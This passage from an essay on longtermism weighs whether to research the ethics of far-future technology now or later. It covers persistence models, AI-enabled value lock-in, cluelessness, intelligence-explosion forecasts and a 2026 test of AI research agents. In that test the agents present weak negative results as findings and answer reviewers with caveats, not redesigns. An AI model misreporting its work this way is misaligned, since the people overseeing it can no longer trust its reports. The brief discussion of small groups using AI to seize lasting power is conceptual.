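The optimist's product is 1.8 million times the pessimist's, although their estimates for any single link differ by at most a factor of 300. Each probability must also be conditional on the earlier links holding. A result clear enough to use is probably easier to explain to a minister, so a pessimist who lowers both probabilities because of the same doubt counts that doubt twice.

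Even a small product can imply a large expected benefit. If success would add a thousandth of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the pessimist's figure still gives an expected gain of 200,000 lives. But this calculation assumes that a decision lasts either for the whole future or not at all, while most decisions that last do so only for a while.

### Events that cancel an effect

Baum and colleagues list two reasons someone might give up on the distant future. Present actions may make no difference to it, or nobody may understand the difference well enough to be guided by it. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, considers the second more serious. He imagines a person with ordinary human abilities who knows the objective chance of every consequence of every action. She could write a book of instructions for putting civilisation on a better course, with enough new theorems and accurate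 predictions to persuade leaders to follow it. Only her knowledge sets her apart, so Tarsney concludes that if the rest of us cannot improve the far future, it is because we do not know enough.

We know little about whether research done today can change a future that distant. Kruus (2025), in the preprint *Axiological Cluelessness*, collects evidence of how quickly forecasts lose accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' predictions about politics and economics declined towards chance within about five years, and population and climate projections rarely go beyond 130 years. Kruus adds an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper that the course of history depends heavily on future discoveries, which nobody can know now because they would then be present ones. Tarsney is slightly less pessimistic about the evidence, noting that Tetlock's experts stayed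 above chance and that nobody has a collection of forecasts over centuries from which to measure accuracy at that range.

Some lasting effects are easy to predict. A person who buries a rustproof object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years, and that it would not be there if she hadn't buried it. But burying it does nobody any good. Tarsney therefore asks about differences that are both important and persistent, such as a civilisation that survives when it would otherwise have died out, or a right that people recognise when they would otherwise have denied it.

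Two kinds of event can cancel the effect of a change made today. Suppose a campaign wins legal protection for digital minds. A later government may repeal the law, or a later movement may arise that would have won the same protection anyway. In either case, the world is from then on as it would have been without the campaign. An effect lasts only if the better state persists and the worse one would have persisted without intervention.

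If cancelling events arrive at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). An effect worth v in each year that it lasts is therefore worth, in total,

∫₀^∞ v e^(−rt) dt = v/r.

With r = 0.001, or one cancelling event every thousand years on average, the total is 1,000v. The effect has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and a less than 1 per cent chance of lasting five thousand. If the law on digital minds did as much good each year as 10,000 years of healthy life, its total value would be ten million healthy years. Whether the Earth stayed habitable for a million years or a billion would make almost no difference to that total. The other three links in the middle column of the table multiply to 0.002, so the research has an expected value of 20,000 healthy years. That would be a good return on one philosopher's salary but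 a poor return on the budget of a large institute.

### What changes if civilisation spreads through space

Tarsney uses this reasoning to compare two ways of spending $1 million. The first, public health in poor countries, yields about 10,000 years of healthy life. The second is work on existential risk, for which he counts only benefits that arrive more than a thousand years from now.

To estimate what the second option achieves, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if it did nothing else for the whole period. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of the labour available in that time, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney thinks this estimate is almost certainly far too low, but he deliberately chooses assumptions unfavourable to longtermism.

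If humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion healthy years annually, as he assumes, the million dollars is worth 0.00012 healthy years for each year that its effect lasts. Dividing by r = 0.001 gives 0.12 healthy years, or about six weeks. The health programme does more good unless r is below 0.000000012, which means no more than one cancelling event every 83 million years, and few people would expect a single planet to be that stable.

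In Tarsney's other model, civilisation spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million people. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, so the integral contains t³e^(−rt) instead of e^(−rt) and is proportional to 1/r⁴ instead of 1/r. Making cancelling events ten times rarer therefore multiplies the total by ten thousand instead of ten, until settlers have filled the Milky Way and stars become scarcer.

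| Average time between cancelling events | Healthy years gained if humanity stays on Earth | Healthy years gained if it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 years | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 100,000 years | 12 | 330 million |
| 1 million years | 120 | 470 billion |

The work on existential risk now beats the health programme if r, the yearly rate of cancelling events, is below about 0.000135, or one every 7,400 years. Tarsney finds it plausible, but hardly obvious, that the true rate is lower. The threshold also depends heavily on the other inputs. If the million dollars raised the chance of survival by 10⁻¹⁰, and the solar system came to support a hundred times as much welfare as it does today, the work would win even for an Earth-bound civilisation, provided cancelling events were rarer than about one every 170 years.

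He then points out that picking one value for r is a mistake when nobody knows it. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity ever spreads through space and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that cancelling events are as rare as one in a million years. The combined chance is one in a million, and a millionth of 470 billion healthy years is 470,000, which is 47 times what the health programme achieves. An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested that some of the more extravagant assumptions about settlement might deserve a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney calls that overconfident, but he concedes that the evidence does not force anyone to agree with him.

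He concludes that the case for longtermism holds for people who maximise expected value whatever the odds. It may not hold for people who distrust tiny chances of vast gains, because on some reasonable views of the world most of the value comes from a combination of assumptions with a joint probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. He also suspects that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions. If a cancelling event occurs every 100,000 years, an expanding civilisation realises 99 per cent of the expected benefit within about a million years.

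This argument supports work on the ethics of far-future technology less strongly than work to prevent extinction. Extinction is very hard to reverse, but later generations can undo a reform of values or institutions, or make one that earlier generations missed. Tarsney therefore expects r, the rate of cancelling events, to be higher for such reforms, possibly much higher. At one cancelling event every thousand years, a reform as valuable as survival itself would produce 3.4 healthy years for his million dollars, even with all the stars included. To match the health programme, the money would have to change the probability of reform by nearly three thousand times as much as he assumed.

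### Could values or institutions become permanent?

Past institutions were fragile for reasons that may not last. Rulers die, and their successors want different things. Officials reinterpret founding documents, and rebels or foreign armies overthrow regimes that have stopped adapting. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at every kind of intellectual work) could remove most of these causes of change.

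Their argument has three steps. First, computers can store many copies of a detailed description of somebody's goals and compare the copies to correct errors, so the goals need not change over time. Second, AI systems built to serve those goals could interpret them in new situations, do the work of officials and soldiers, and check one another for drift. Third, no internal rival could overthrow an institution that relied on these systems and had most of the world's economic and military power behind it. They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its founders' goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This is a claim about what the technology would make feasible, not about whether anyone would build such an institution.

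In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, MacAskill argues that several events with very persistent effects are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now living. He rejects the common view that preventing extinction is the only predictable way to improve the distant future. A summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, lists six such events. AI could enforce the rules of an institution, a few people could gain power over the whole world, and settlers could spread through space. Some beings could become immortal, engineers could design new kinds of beings in large numbers, and people could permanently alter their own characters. These changes could last because, for example, an immortal ruler would never face a succession crisis, and designers could make new beings fond of the order they are born into. MacAskill says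 he is not very confident that these events will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to make work on steering them very valuable.

The formula v/r shows why a modest likelihood could be enough. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that a given reform faces a cancelling event every century, and a 1 per cent chance that it becomes locked in and faces one every million years. Its expected value is

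0.99 × 100v + 0.01 × 1,000,000v = 10,099v.

The unlikely case accounts for 99 per cent of the total, so someone who doubts that lock-in will ever happen needs to be very sure it won't before treating the reform as if it would last only a century.

The economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that nothing would be locked in for ever because even a power that dominated civilisation on Earth would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This is true if his model of aliens is right, but a billion years is long enough for today's research to matter. With one cancelling event every billion years, Tarsney's million dollars is worth about 47,000 healthy years even if humanity never leaves the Earth. Hanson's more troubling point is that, as he reads MacAskill, preventing the fastest-spreading culture from becoming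 entrenched would take a central power strong enough to halt change for a while. That power may be able to go on halting change, so the safeguard could itself cause lock-in.

Lock-in would make the effects of a decision last, but it would not make decision-makers more likely to use research. The people best placed to make their values permanent would be those who controlled the most capable AI, and a dictator has little reason to consult research on ethics. Research is more likely to matter before anyone has that much control, while many governments and companies still have to justify themselves to one another. When that period will end depends on when advanced AI arrives.

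### A treaty written before the technology

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967, less than ten years after the first satellite and more than two years before anyone walked on the Moon. It forbids any nation to appropriate the Moon or another celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, occupying it or any other means. Its parties promise not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit and accept responsibility for what their private companies do in space. More than a hundred states have joined, including all the leading space powers.

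Those rules left a lot open. The treaty does not say whether a company that mines an asteroid owns the metal. The United States passed a law in 2015 recognising its citizens' title to resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg followed with a similar law in 2017. Critics regard this as an indirect form of appropriation. Under the Moon Agreement of 1979, countries promised to set up an international system for sharing such resources, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. The 1967 treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit either, and any party can leave on a year's notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start designing a framework now for property claims on resources beyond Earth, which would fill the largest of these gaps.

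The Czech lawyer Vladimír Mandl published a book on space law in 1932, decades before the Outer Space Treaty, but it is hard to show that diplomats acted because of such scholarship. Both superpowers had their own reasons to limit an expensive rivalry, and they might have agreed on much the same text without it.

The treaty has been in force for almost sixty years, which is impressive for an agreement between Cold War enemies but weak evidence about the very long run. If treaties like this one met a cancelling event once a century on average, 55 per cent of them would last 59 years. If they met one every million years, nearly all of them would. The treaty's survival is therefore less than twice as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. The ban on appropriation has also faced little pressure, because nobody has yet been able to make money by breaking it.

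Even so, both sides of the mining dispute base their arguments on the treaty's wording. Its drafters influenced, but did not settle, a debate that became practical half a century later. Research on the ethics of space or digital minds might have similar influence, even if no rule lasts a million years.

### When nobody knows whether an effect is good

The last link in the chain, the effect on the distant future, is the hardest to estimate. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves considers what happens if you stop on your way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both your journeys, and of the journeys of people whose paths you cross. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child it is. Everything that child and his or her descendants do is then partly a consequence of your stopping. These consequences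 will almost certainly outweigh the good you did for the old lady, but you have no idea whether they will be good or bad overall.

Greaves rejects two comforting views about the distant effects of our acts. The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that effects fade like ripples on a pond, but the number of people whose identity depends on an act grows with each generation. The second view is that the good and bad effects will cancel out. If each effect is like a random step forwards or backwards, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 10,000 steps it is on the order of 100 steps.

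Greaves's own answer is that the effects cancel in *expectation*. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally credible one in which walking past her does. We should give the two possibilities equal probability, so we can decide by the foreseeable good alone. Greaves calls such cases simple. Her answer relies on some version of the principle of indifference, under which we give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. For example, a book of unknown colour would have a one-in-two chance of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a much smaller chance if the options are all the colours we can name. Greaves thinks that a restricted version is safe and clearly applies to the case of the old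 lady.

In complex cases, the reasons on each side are of different kinds, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be bad and that it would be good, and they do not mirror each other as the two stories about the dictator do.

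Most proposals about far-future technology seem to be complex cases. Giving digital minds legal rights early might prevent cruelty on an enormous scale. It might also give political power to whoever can make the most copies of such minds, or write a mistaken theory of consciousness into law just before the law becomes hard to change. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we cannot assume they cancel out.

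One way to describe our position is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose early rights would be worth +100 if they turned out well and −100 if they turned out badly, and the evidence supports any probability of success between 40 and 70 per cent. Their expected value is then anywhere from −20 to +40, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Greaves considers three rules for choosing between such options. The first permits an option unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range, so both options are permissible. The second permits an option only if no alternative is better on any probability in the range, so neither is permissible. Under the third, it is indeterminate which option is permissible. She thinks the third comes closest to explaining the deep discomfort people feel about such choices, but she does not claim to have shown that the discomfort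 is justified.

She gives two reasons for doubt. First, a rational person may just have to act on her best estimate of the probability. Second, people often face complex choices, such as which degree to take, whether to have children, or whether a government should raise taxes for schools, and few conclude that they have no idea what to do. But people get some feedback on those choices, and societies have made similar ones often enough to learn from them, whereas nobody has observed how granting rights to digital minds affects a civilisation over the next ten thousand years.

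*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Tarsney's results are also vulnerable to this problem because his models assume precise probabilities. He expects the case for longtermism to be harder to make without that assumption.

### Whether the future is good on balance

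Kruus extends the worry from single actions to the future as a whole. Arguments for preventing extinction usually assume that the average future life is well worth living, for a hundred million years or longer. He asks what justifies that assumption if forecasts fail within a century. In the strong form of his view, we know nothing about whether the distant future contains more good than bad. For every possible utopia there is an equally plausible dystopia, so on this view the expected value of the distant future is zero.

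Preventing extinction would then be worth only the lives of people now living. Kruus tests this on a published proposal to spend $250 billion on global health systems to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its current level. If 10¹⁶ life-years are at stake, and the highest estimate of the risk is right, each life-year saved costs about 12 cents. If only the eight billion people now alive count, at 50 years each, 4 × 10¹¹ life-years are at stake, which is 25,000 times fewer. Kruus's table gives the new cost as about $32 per life-year, but his formula and inputs give about $3,100. The correction strengthens his argument, because he estimates that the best global health charities save a life-year for around $100.

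The strong form goes too far, however. People try to bring about utopias and avoid dystopias, so the two are not symmetrical in the way the two stories about the dictator are. These efforts often fail, and some people want things that are terrible for everyone else, but it would be surprising if all that effort made no difference to the odds. Tarsney adds that the expected value would be close to zero only if the possible goods and evils balanced almost exactly, which is improbable. He still thinks the worry deserves study, since civilisations might drift back and forth between good and bad institutions over very long periods.

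In Kruus's weaker form of the argument, we know only a little about the future's value. How much this matters depends on the number of future people. He asks how likely a good future must be for the future's expected value to reach that of 10¹⁴ good lives. The required probability is barely over 50 per cent with 10²⁴ future people, about 50.01 per cent with 10¹⁸, and 100 per cent with 10¹⁴.

Doubt about the future's overall value weakens the case for ensuring survival more than the case for improving the future's quality. Suppose that, if humanity survives, the future is equally likely to be worth +1,000 or −1,000. Ensuring survival then has an expected value of zero. Raising the odds of the good future from 50 to 51 per cent is worth 20, as is a one-point rise from 30 per cent. For somebody in Kruus's position, then, working on the ethics of far-future technology would be better than working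 to prevent extinction, provided she could tell which policies improve the odds, and cluelessness about actions is still an obstacle to that.

### Research as a way to become less clueless

Research can help with precisely that. Imagine a policy on digital minds that is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100. Adopting it blindly has an expected value of zero. Now suppose that a research programme will report whether the policy is good, and that its report is right 60 per cent of the time. If governments adopt the policy only after a favourable report, they adopt it half the time, and in those cases it is good with a probability of 60 per cent. The expected value is

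0.5 × (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100) = 10.

Perfect research would be worth 50, and research no better than a coin toss would be worth nothing. Not knowing whether a policy would help or harm is therefore a reason to study it before acting, as long as the study beats chance and someone uses the results. This fits Tarsney's conclusion that what we lack is knowledge.

But no one could check the 60 per cent. Unlike a doctor, who finds out within months whether a drug works as predicted, a philosopher who predicts how a constitution for digital minds will perform over ten thousand years never finds out, so she could be doing no better than a coin toss without knowing it. Research also has side effects, since a paper on how to protect a good constitution from tampering would be just as useful to someone who wanted to protect a bad one.

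Researchers can reduce this problem by working on decisions whose results will be known sooner. The essays in Forethought's *better futures* include "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways of keeping options open. For example, governments might agree on asteroid-mining rules that expire after twenty years unless renewed. The drafters would need to foresee two decades rather than ten thousand years, and their successors could correct their mistakes. Such an agreement is meant to be cancelled, so its direct value is small by the formula v/r. Most of its long-term value would come from preventing anyone from permanently seizing the asteroids in the meantime, and it could fail if one country grew strong enough during the twenty years to ignore any later rules.

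## Must the work be done now, or can it be left to later people or to AI?

Researchers could work on something else until far-future technology is closer and leave its ethical questions to later people, who will know more but may find it much harder to change anything. A government that signs a twenty-year agreement on asteroid mining similarly leaves the harder questions to better-informed successors.

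Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early on, when it is still easy to steer, and that by the time the effects are clear, society has come to depend on it. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes the loss of control to the people and institutions that arrange their affairs around a technology and then have an interest in keeping it. For example, before anyone builds a digital mind, a legislature could easily forbid companies to sell copies of one, but it would have little idea which minds can suffer. Once a billion of them answer telephones and write software, scientists may know much more about their suffering, but the firms that rely on them will lobby against a ban.

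Collingridge thought that planners at the start of a technology's life decide in ignorance, without even reliable probabilities. If so, that would rule out most of the expected-value calculations that longtermists use. He advised planners to prefer decisions they could later correct or reverse.

The dilemma still leaves a period when people have both some knowledge of a technology and some control over it. Suppose that knowledge of the technology rises steadily from 10 to 90 per cent of what people will ever know, that control falls steadily from 90 to 10 per cent, and that the good a decision can do is proportional to the product of the two. That product is 0.09 at the beginning and end, and 0.25 halfway through. If the whole change takes forty years, the product stays above 0.2 for about 22 of them. If it takes four years, that window lasts a little over two, and many treaties take longer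 than that to negotiate. Early research is an attempt to increase knowledge while people still have control, and it matters most when the window is short.

### Which work gains from an early start

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord set out what makes labour more or less valuable at different times. His main reason for waiting is nearsightedness, the difficulty of telling far in advance which work will matter. People who wait can choose better. For example, someone might spend ten years making a certain kind of AI safer, and then learn that a different kind mattered more, that the real problem was regulation, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

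There are four reasons to start early, and they apply to different kinds of work. The table's examples come from the ethics of far-future technology, which Ord's essay does not discuss.

| Kind of work | When it is worth most | Why | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course setting | Early | A wrong direction costs more the longer people follow it | Deciding whether digital minds need more attention than space law |
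| Self-improvement | Early | A lasting skill pays off for longer | A philosopher learns enough neuroscience to judge theories of consciousness |
| Growth | Early | New people bring in more people | A university starts a graduate course |
| Research in many stages | Fairly early | Each stage has to wait for the one before | A theory of suffering, then a test for it, then a legal standard |
| Specific research | Late | The problem will be easier to see | A detailed constitution for a society of copied minds |

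Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research would be worth less than a tenth as much if done now rather than later, and that work on growth or direction would be worth ten times as much. These figures are guesses, and he was least sure about research done in stages, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years. He also allowed that some specific research has to come early, to find out whether a risk is real or to make the subject respectable enough to attract academics. One commenter on the essay added that a field attracts people who want to do research by doing interesting research, and that only talking about it attracts people who like to talk.

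Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate was that there was an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He recommended putting more effort into direction, skills and growth over the following decade, and more into specific research after that. That decade ended in 2024, so by his schedule specific research should already be taking a larger share of the effort, even if forecasts had stayed the same.

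The date of a technology is also uncertain, which favours early work. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) concludes that, other things being equal, people should prefer earlier work and work on risks that might come early. Research planned for 2045 is useless if the technology arrives in 2035. Another of Ord's commenters noted that if a risk arrives early, few people will have prepared for it, so each of them will have done a larger share of the work.

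An example shows how these reasons trade off. Suppose a technology has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in ten years, and otherwise arrives in forty. If it arrives late, an hour of research today is worth 1 unit, and an hour in twenty years' time is worth 10, following Ord's guess. If it arrives early, the later hour is worth nothing, but today's hour is worth 20, because so few others will have studied the question. Then

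an hour now is worth 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8,

an hour in twenty years is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Waiting is better. But if the chance of early arrival is 40 per cent, the values are 8.6 and 6, and starting now is better. The two options are equally good at about 31 per cent. Other inputs would move that threshold, but on any reasonable inputs the chance of early arrival greatly affects the answer.

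### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that early arrival is likely. They start with "AI research effort", the number of human researchers it would take to match the research-relevant thinking that AI systems do. In the trends they cite, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would allow 25 times as many copies of a model to run each year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year.

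Fast growth in AI research effort matters little while AI does a tiny share of the world's research, so they also claim that it will catch up with the effort of all human researchers. They consider this likely within two decades and possible well within one. From then on, total research effort would grow at the pace of AI research rather than that of the human workforce. Even in their conservative scenario, where electricity shortages have stopped training runs from getting larger, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after catching up, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

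More effort does not produce proportionally more technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from growth economics, in which A is the level of technology and S is research effort:

growth rate of A = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4).

The first exponent reflects researchers duplicating each other's work, so doubling their number speeds up progress by only 68 per cent. The second reflects easy discoveries being made first, so each doubling of the level of technology cuts the growth rate to about a fifth of what it was, unless effort increases.

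Making progress ten times faster straight away takes about 21.5 times as much research effort (10^(1/0.75)). Effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year to maintain that pace as discoveries get harder, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. A century of progress in ten years therefore needs roughly 620 times as much research effort. In the conservative scenario there is ten million times as much, enough in this model for more than three hundred years of progress.

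The obvious objection is that research needs experiments as well as thinking. Drug trials take time, particle accelerators cost billions, and an extra million theorists cannot make cells grow faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that average progress could still be very fast if mathematics, computer science and simulation advanced rapidly enough, and that researchers could use so much extra thinking to learn far more from each experiment. They raise the effort required to ten thousand times the present level, which still leaves a thousandfold margin.

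That margin depends on how much extra researchers add when there are already many. In a variant that MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Phil Trammell, progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because most of the remaining work has to happen in sequence. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about thirteen times faster, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear under this assumption. Nobody has multiplied the world's researchers by ten million, so the data cannot show whether the assumption holds at that scale.

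AI might also improve its own software, and the improved AI might then do the same. This loop continues only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at about 50%, but the conservative scenario does not assume one. They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not before 2100 and could easily start in the next ten years.

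Human deliberation would not speed up along with technology, which is the important point for ethics. They compare the effect to living through the twentieth century's inventions while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would need to decide on the standing of digital minds and the ownership of asteroids within a few years of each other, while elections, court cases and changes of mind would take as long as they do now.

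### Which questions can AI answer for us?

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that philosophers should wait. If superintelligent AI is hostile, nobody will be able to use a theory of property in space. If it does what people want, it can work out a better theory than ours. On this view, the only preparation worth making is to keep AI under control.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can be left to AI. If AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, there is little point in searching for them by hand today, since a few months of the new method would produce far more than the old one had. But they think other problems will arrive before AI can help, or can be solved only before then.

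| Problem | Can it wait for superintelligence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A small group uses AI to seize power | No | AI of moderate ability might be enough, and the group would then control whatever came later |
| AI distorts public debate | No | The damage could start before AI can help govern it |
| Claims on resources in space | No | Agreements made soon could set precedents |
| The standing of digital minds | No | Chances to shape the first laws and norms may close early |
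| Atomically precise manufacturing | Mostly | It will probably come late in the explosion |
| Technology that alters people's preferences | Mostly | It will probably come late too |

They therefore consider atomically precise manufacturing and much of radical enhancement to be far-future technologies with little urgency. They would still like a few people to become experts in these subjects, since developments in one area could affect the others.

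One of their reasons for acting early is that nobody yet knows who will win the race for superintelligence. They suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose each country values resources in proportion to their square root, so that half of everything is worth 71 per cent as much as all of it. Each will then prefer an even split to a race as long as it thinks its chance of winning is below 71 per cent. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has no reason to sign, and neither will sign now if both are sure they will win. A good theory of how to share the proceeds would therefore be much less useful after the race than before it.

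Time lags are another reason to do the work now. A treaty takes years to negotiate, officials stay in office for fixed terms, and a minister who has never thought about digital minds cannot catch up in a week. Early work can affect who has access to superintelligent advice and whether that advice flatters them. It could also make such advice available sooner, for example by collecting the data and defining the questions that a useful AI adviser would need.

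Much of what MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to do now is practical or political. They want developers to build AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, and governments to let civil servants use the best models. They would like decision-makers to agree on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. While those researchers still have bargaining power, they could form a union and refuse to work for reckless employers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss ways to slow the explosion down, including compulsory tests before a model's release.

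Three items on the list depend heavily on moral philosophy. The first is to decide what AI systems should do in rare but important situations, such as when a president gives an order that may violate the constitution. The second is to decide which rights digital minds should have, perhaps including a right to end an unbearable existence and not be restored from a saved copy. MacAskill and Moorhouse say research is the most important work on this subject at present. The third is to regulate claims in space, for instance through rules that take effect once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the Earth's. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on outer space by about 2027, though they base much of this on private correspondence with senior international civil servants.

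### The case for waiting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of the future that makes these questions seem close. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but remained under ordinary human control. They contrast this with both the hopeful and the fearful visions of AI as a superintelligent being, almost a separate species.

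The argument depends on the delay between an invention and its effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into steps. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. Individuals start to use it, and eventually whole organisations rearrange their work around it. Each step has its own speed limits, and he expects the transformative effects of AI to take decades. A test of a model's ability measures only the first step. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes the delay to the need to build products, change how organisations work, and deal with regulation.

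If this is right, a century of inventions in a decade would not bring a century of social change in a decade. Hospitals, courts and factories would adopt the inventions at their own pace, and society would have time for the trial and error that MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would lose. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute has published in full, rejects a sudden takeoff and therefore argues that planning for a more distant future is premature, since people will be better able to prepare for it once the nearer future arrives. Ord's point about nearsightedness also supports waiting. So does people's poor record of predicting how others will use a technology, which the law professor Matthew Tokson emphasises in work that the newsletter Import AI (2026) describes.

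Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, meaning many separate defences spread across society, because a policy of keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands depends on a single barrier and fails if that barrier fails. Much of that investment would be worthwhile under almost any forecast.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, among them that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to AI progress. But even if the limits are real, they affect some moral questions far more than others. Settling the solar system takes rockets and factories, so slow adoption would delay it. A digital mind that can suffer could exist on one company's servers before AI was widely adopted, and a small group trying to seize power with AI would not need wide adoption either. Slow adoption therefore gives philosophers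 more time to work on the ethics of settling space than on the ethics of digital minds.

Another argument for waiting depends on fast AI progress. Bostrom, quoted by MacAskill and Moorhouse, once speculated that human brains are so badly suited to philosophy that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. If an AI system could do a philosopher's life's work in an afternoon, thirty years of human effort on the rights of copied minds would save it less than an afternoon. On this argument, philosophers would do better to help with present problems and leave distant ones to later people or AI.

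This is a good argument for postponing questions that nobody needs to answer before such a system exists, but a weaker one for having done no work by then. A clinical trial can show whether a drug designed by an AI system works, but there is no comparable trial for a theory of rights, so somebody has to judge the reasoning. People who had never studied the question would find it hard to tell a sound theory from a persuasive one. The system's makers will also have trained it towards some moral outlook before asking it anything. They have to decide what would make it a good judge before they can delegate ethics to it, and that decision is itself an ethical one.

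### What AI researchers can do in 2026

The case for leaving the work to AI is stronger if AI can already do research without a fixed target, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that an Anthropic researcher said recursive self-improvement has already begun "in the broadest sense", and that the company's models write most of the code for their successors. However, writing code to a known specification is a different task from deciding what to investigate.

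Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the second ability in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and extra computing power for experiments. They also had internet access, but could not look up the answers because the papers had not been published. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

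The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like those the human authors took, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A second test on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own software, produced nearly all the same failures.

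Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew the papers were machine-written and had already chosen their own way of answering the question. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, had also publicly predicted that AI would have slow effects. However, Kirgis and colleagues released their reviews for other experts to check, along with the logs and agent-written paper for the question whose original paper is now public. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Opus 5. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mentions preliminary results suggesting that Opus 5 already matches human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

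AI systems have beaten human experts on several research tasks where a program scores each attempt, but the agents in the 2026 test failed where they had to judge for themselves whether they had solved the problem. Philosophy is more like the second case, because philosophers have no program to score their work. A newer model may already do much better at open-ended work, but nobody can infer from coding results that it will be a good moral philosopher, or that people would recognise one.

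### How far the forecasts diverge

The same update gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts, as of August 2026, of when an "automated coder" will arrive. The group defines this as AI so useful that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of its methods starts from how much AI speeds up those engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI now makes them twice as fast and that an automated coder would make them twenty times as fast. He also estimates that the gain over their original speed doubles every five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times the original speed, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

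Small disagreements about the present change this date considerably. Kokotajlo treats a speed-up of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. The excess over 1 would then have to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes almost nine doublings and puts the date in 2030. A separate method compares events with *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025. By this measure, progress is running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed, and at 75 per cent an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Another of the forecasters gives a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035, adjusted down from the model's 70 and nearly 90 per cent. All these forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

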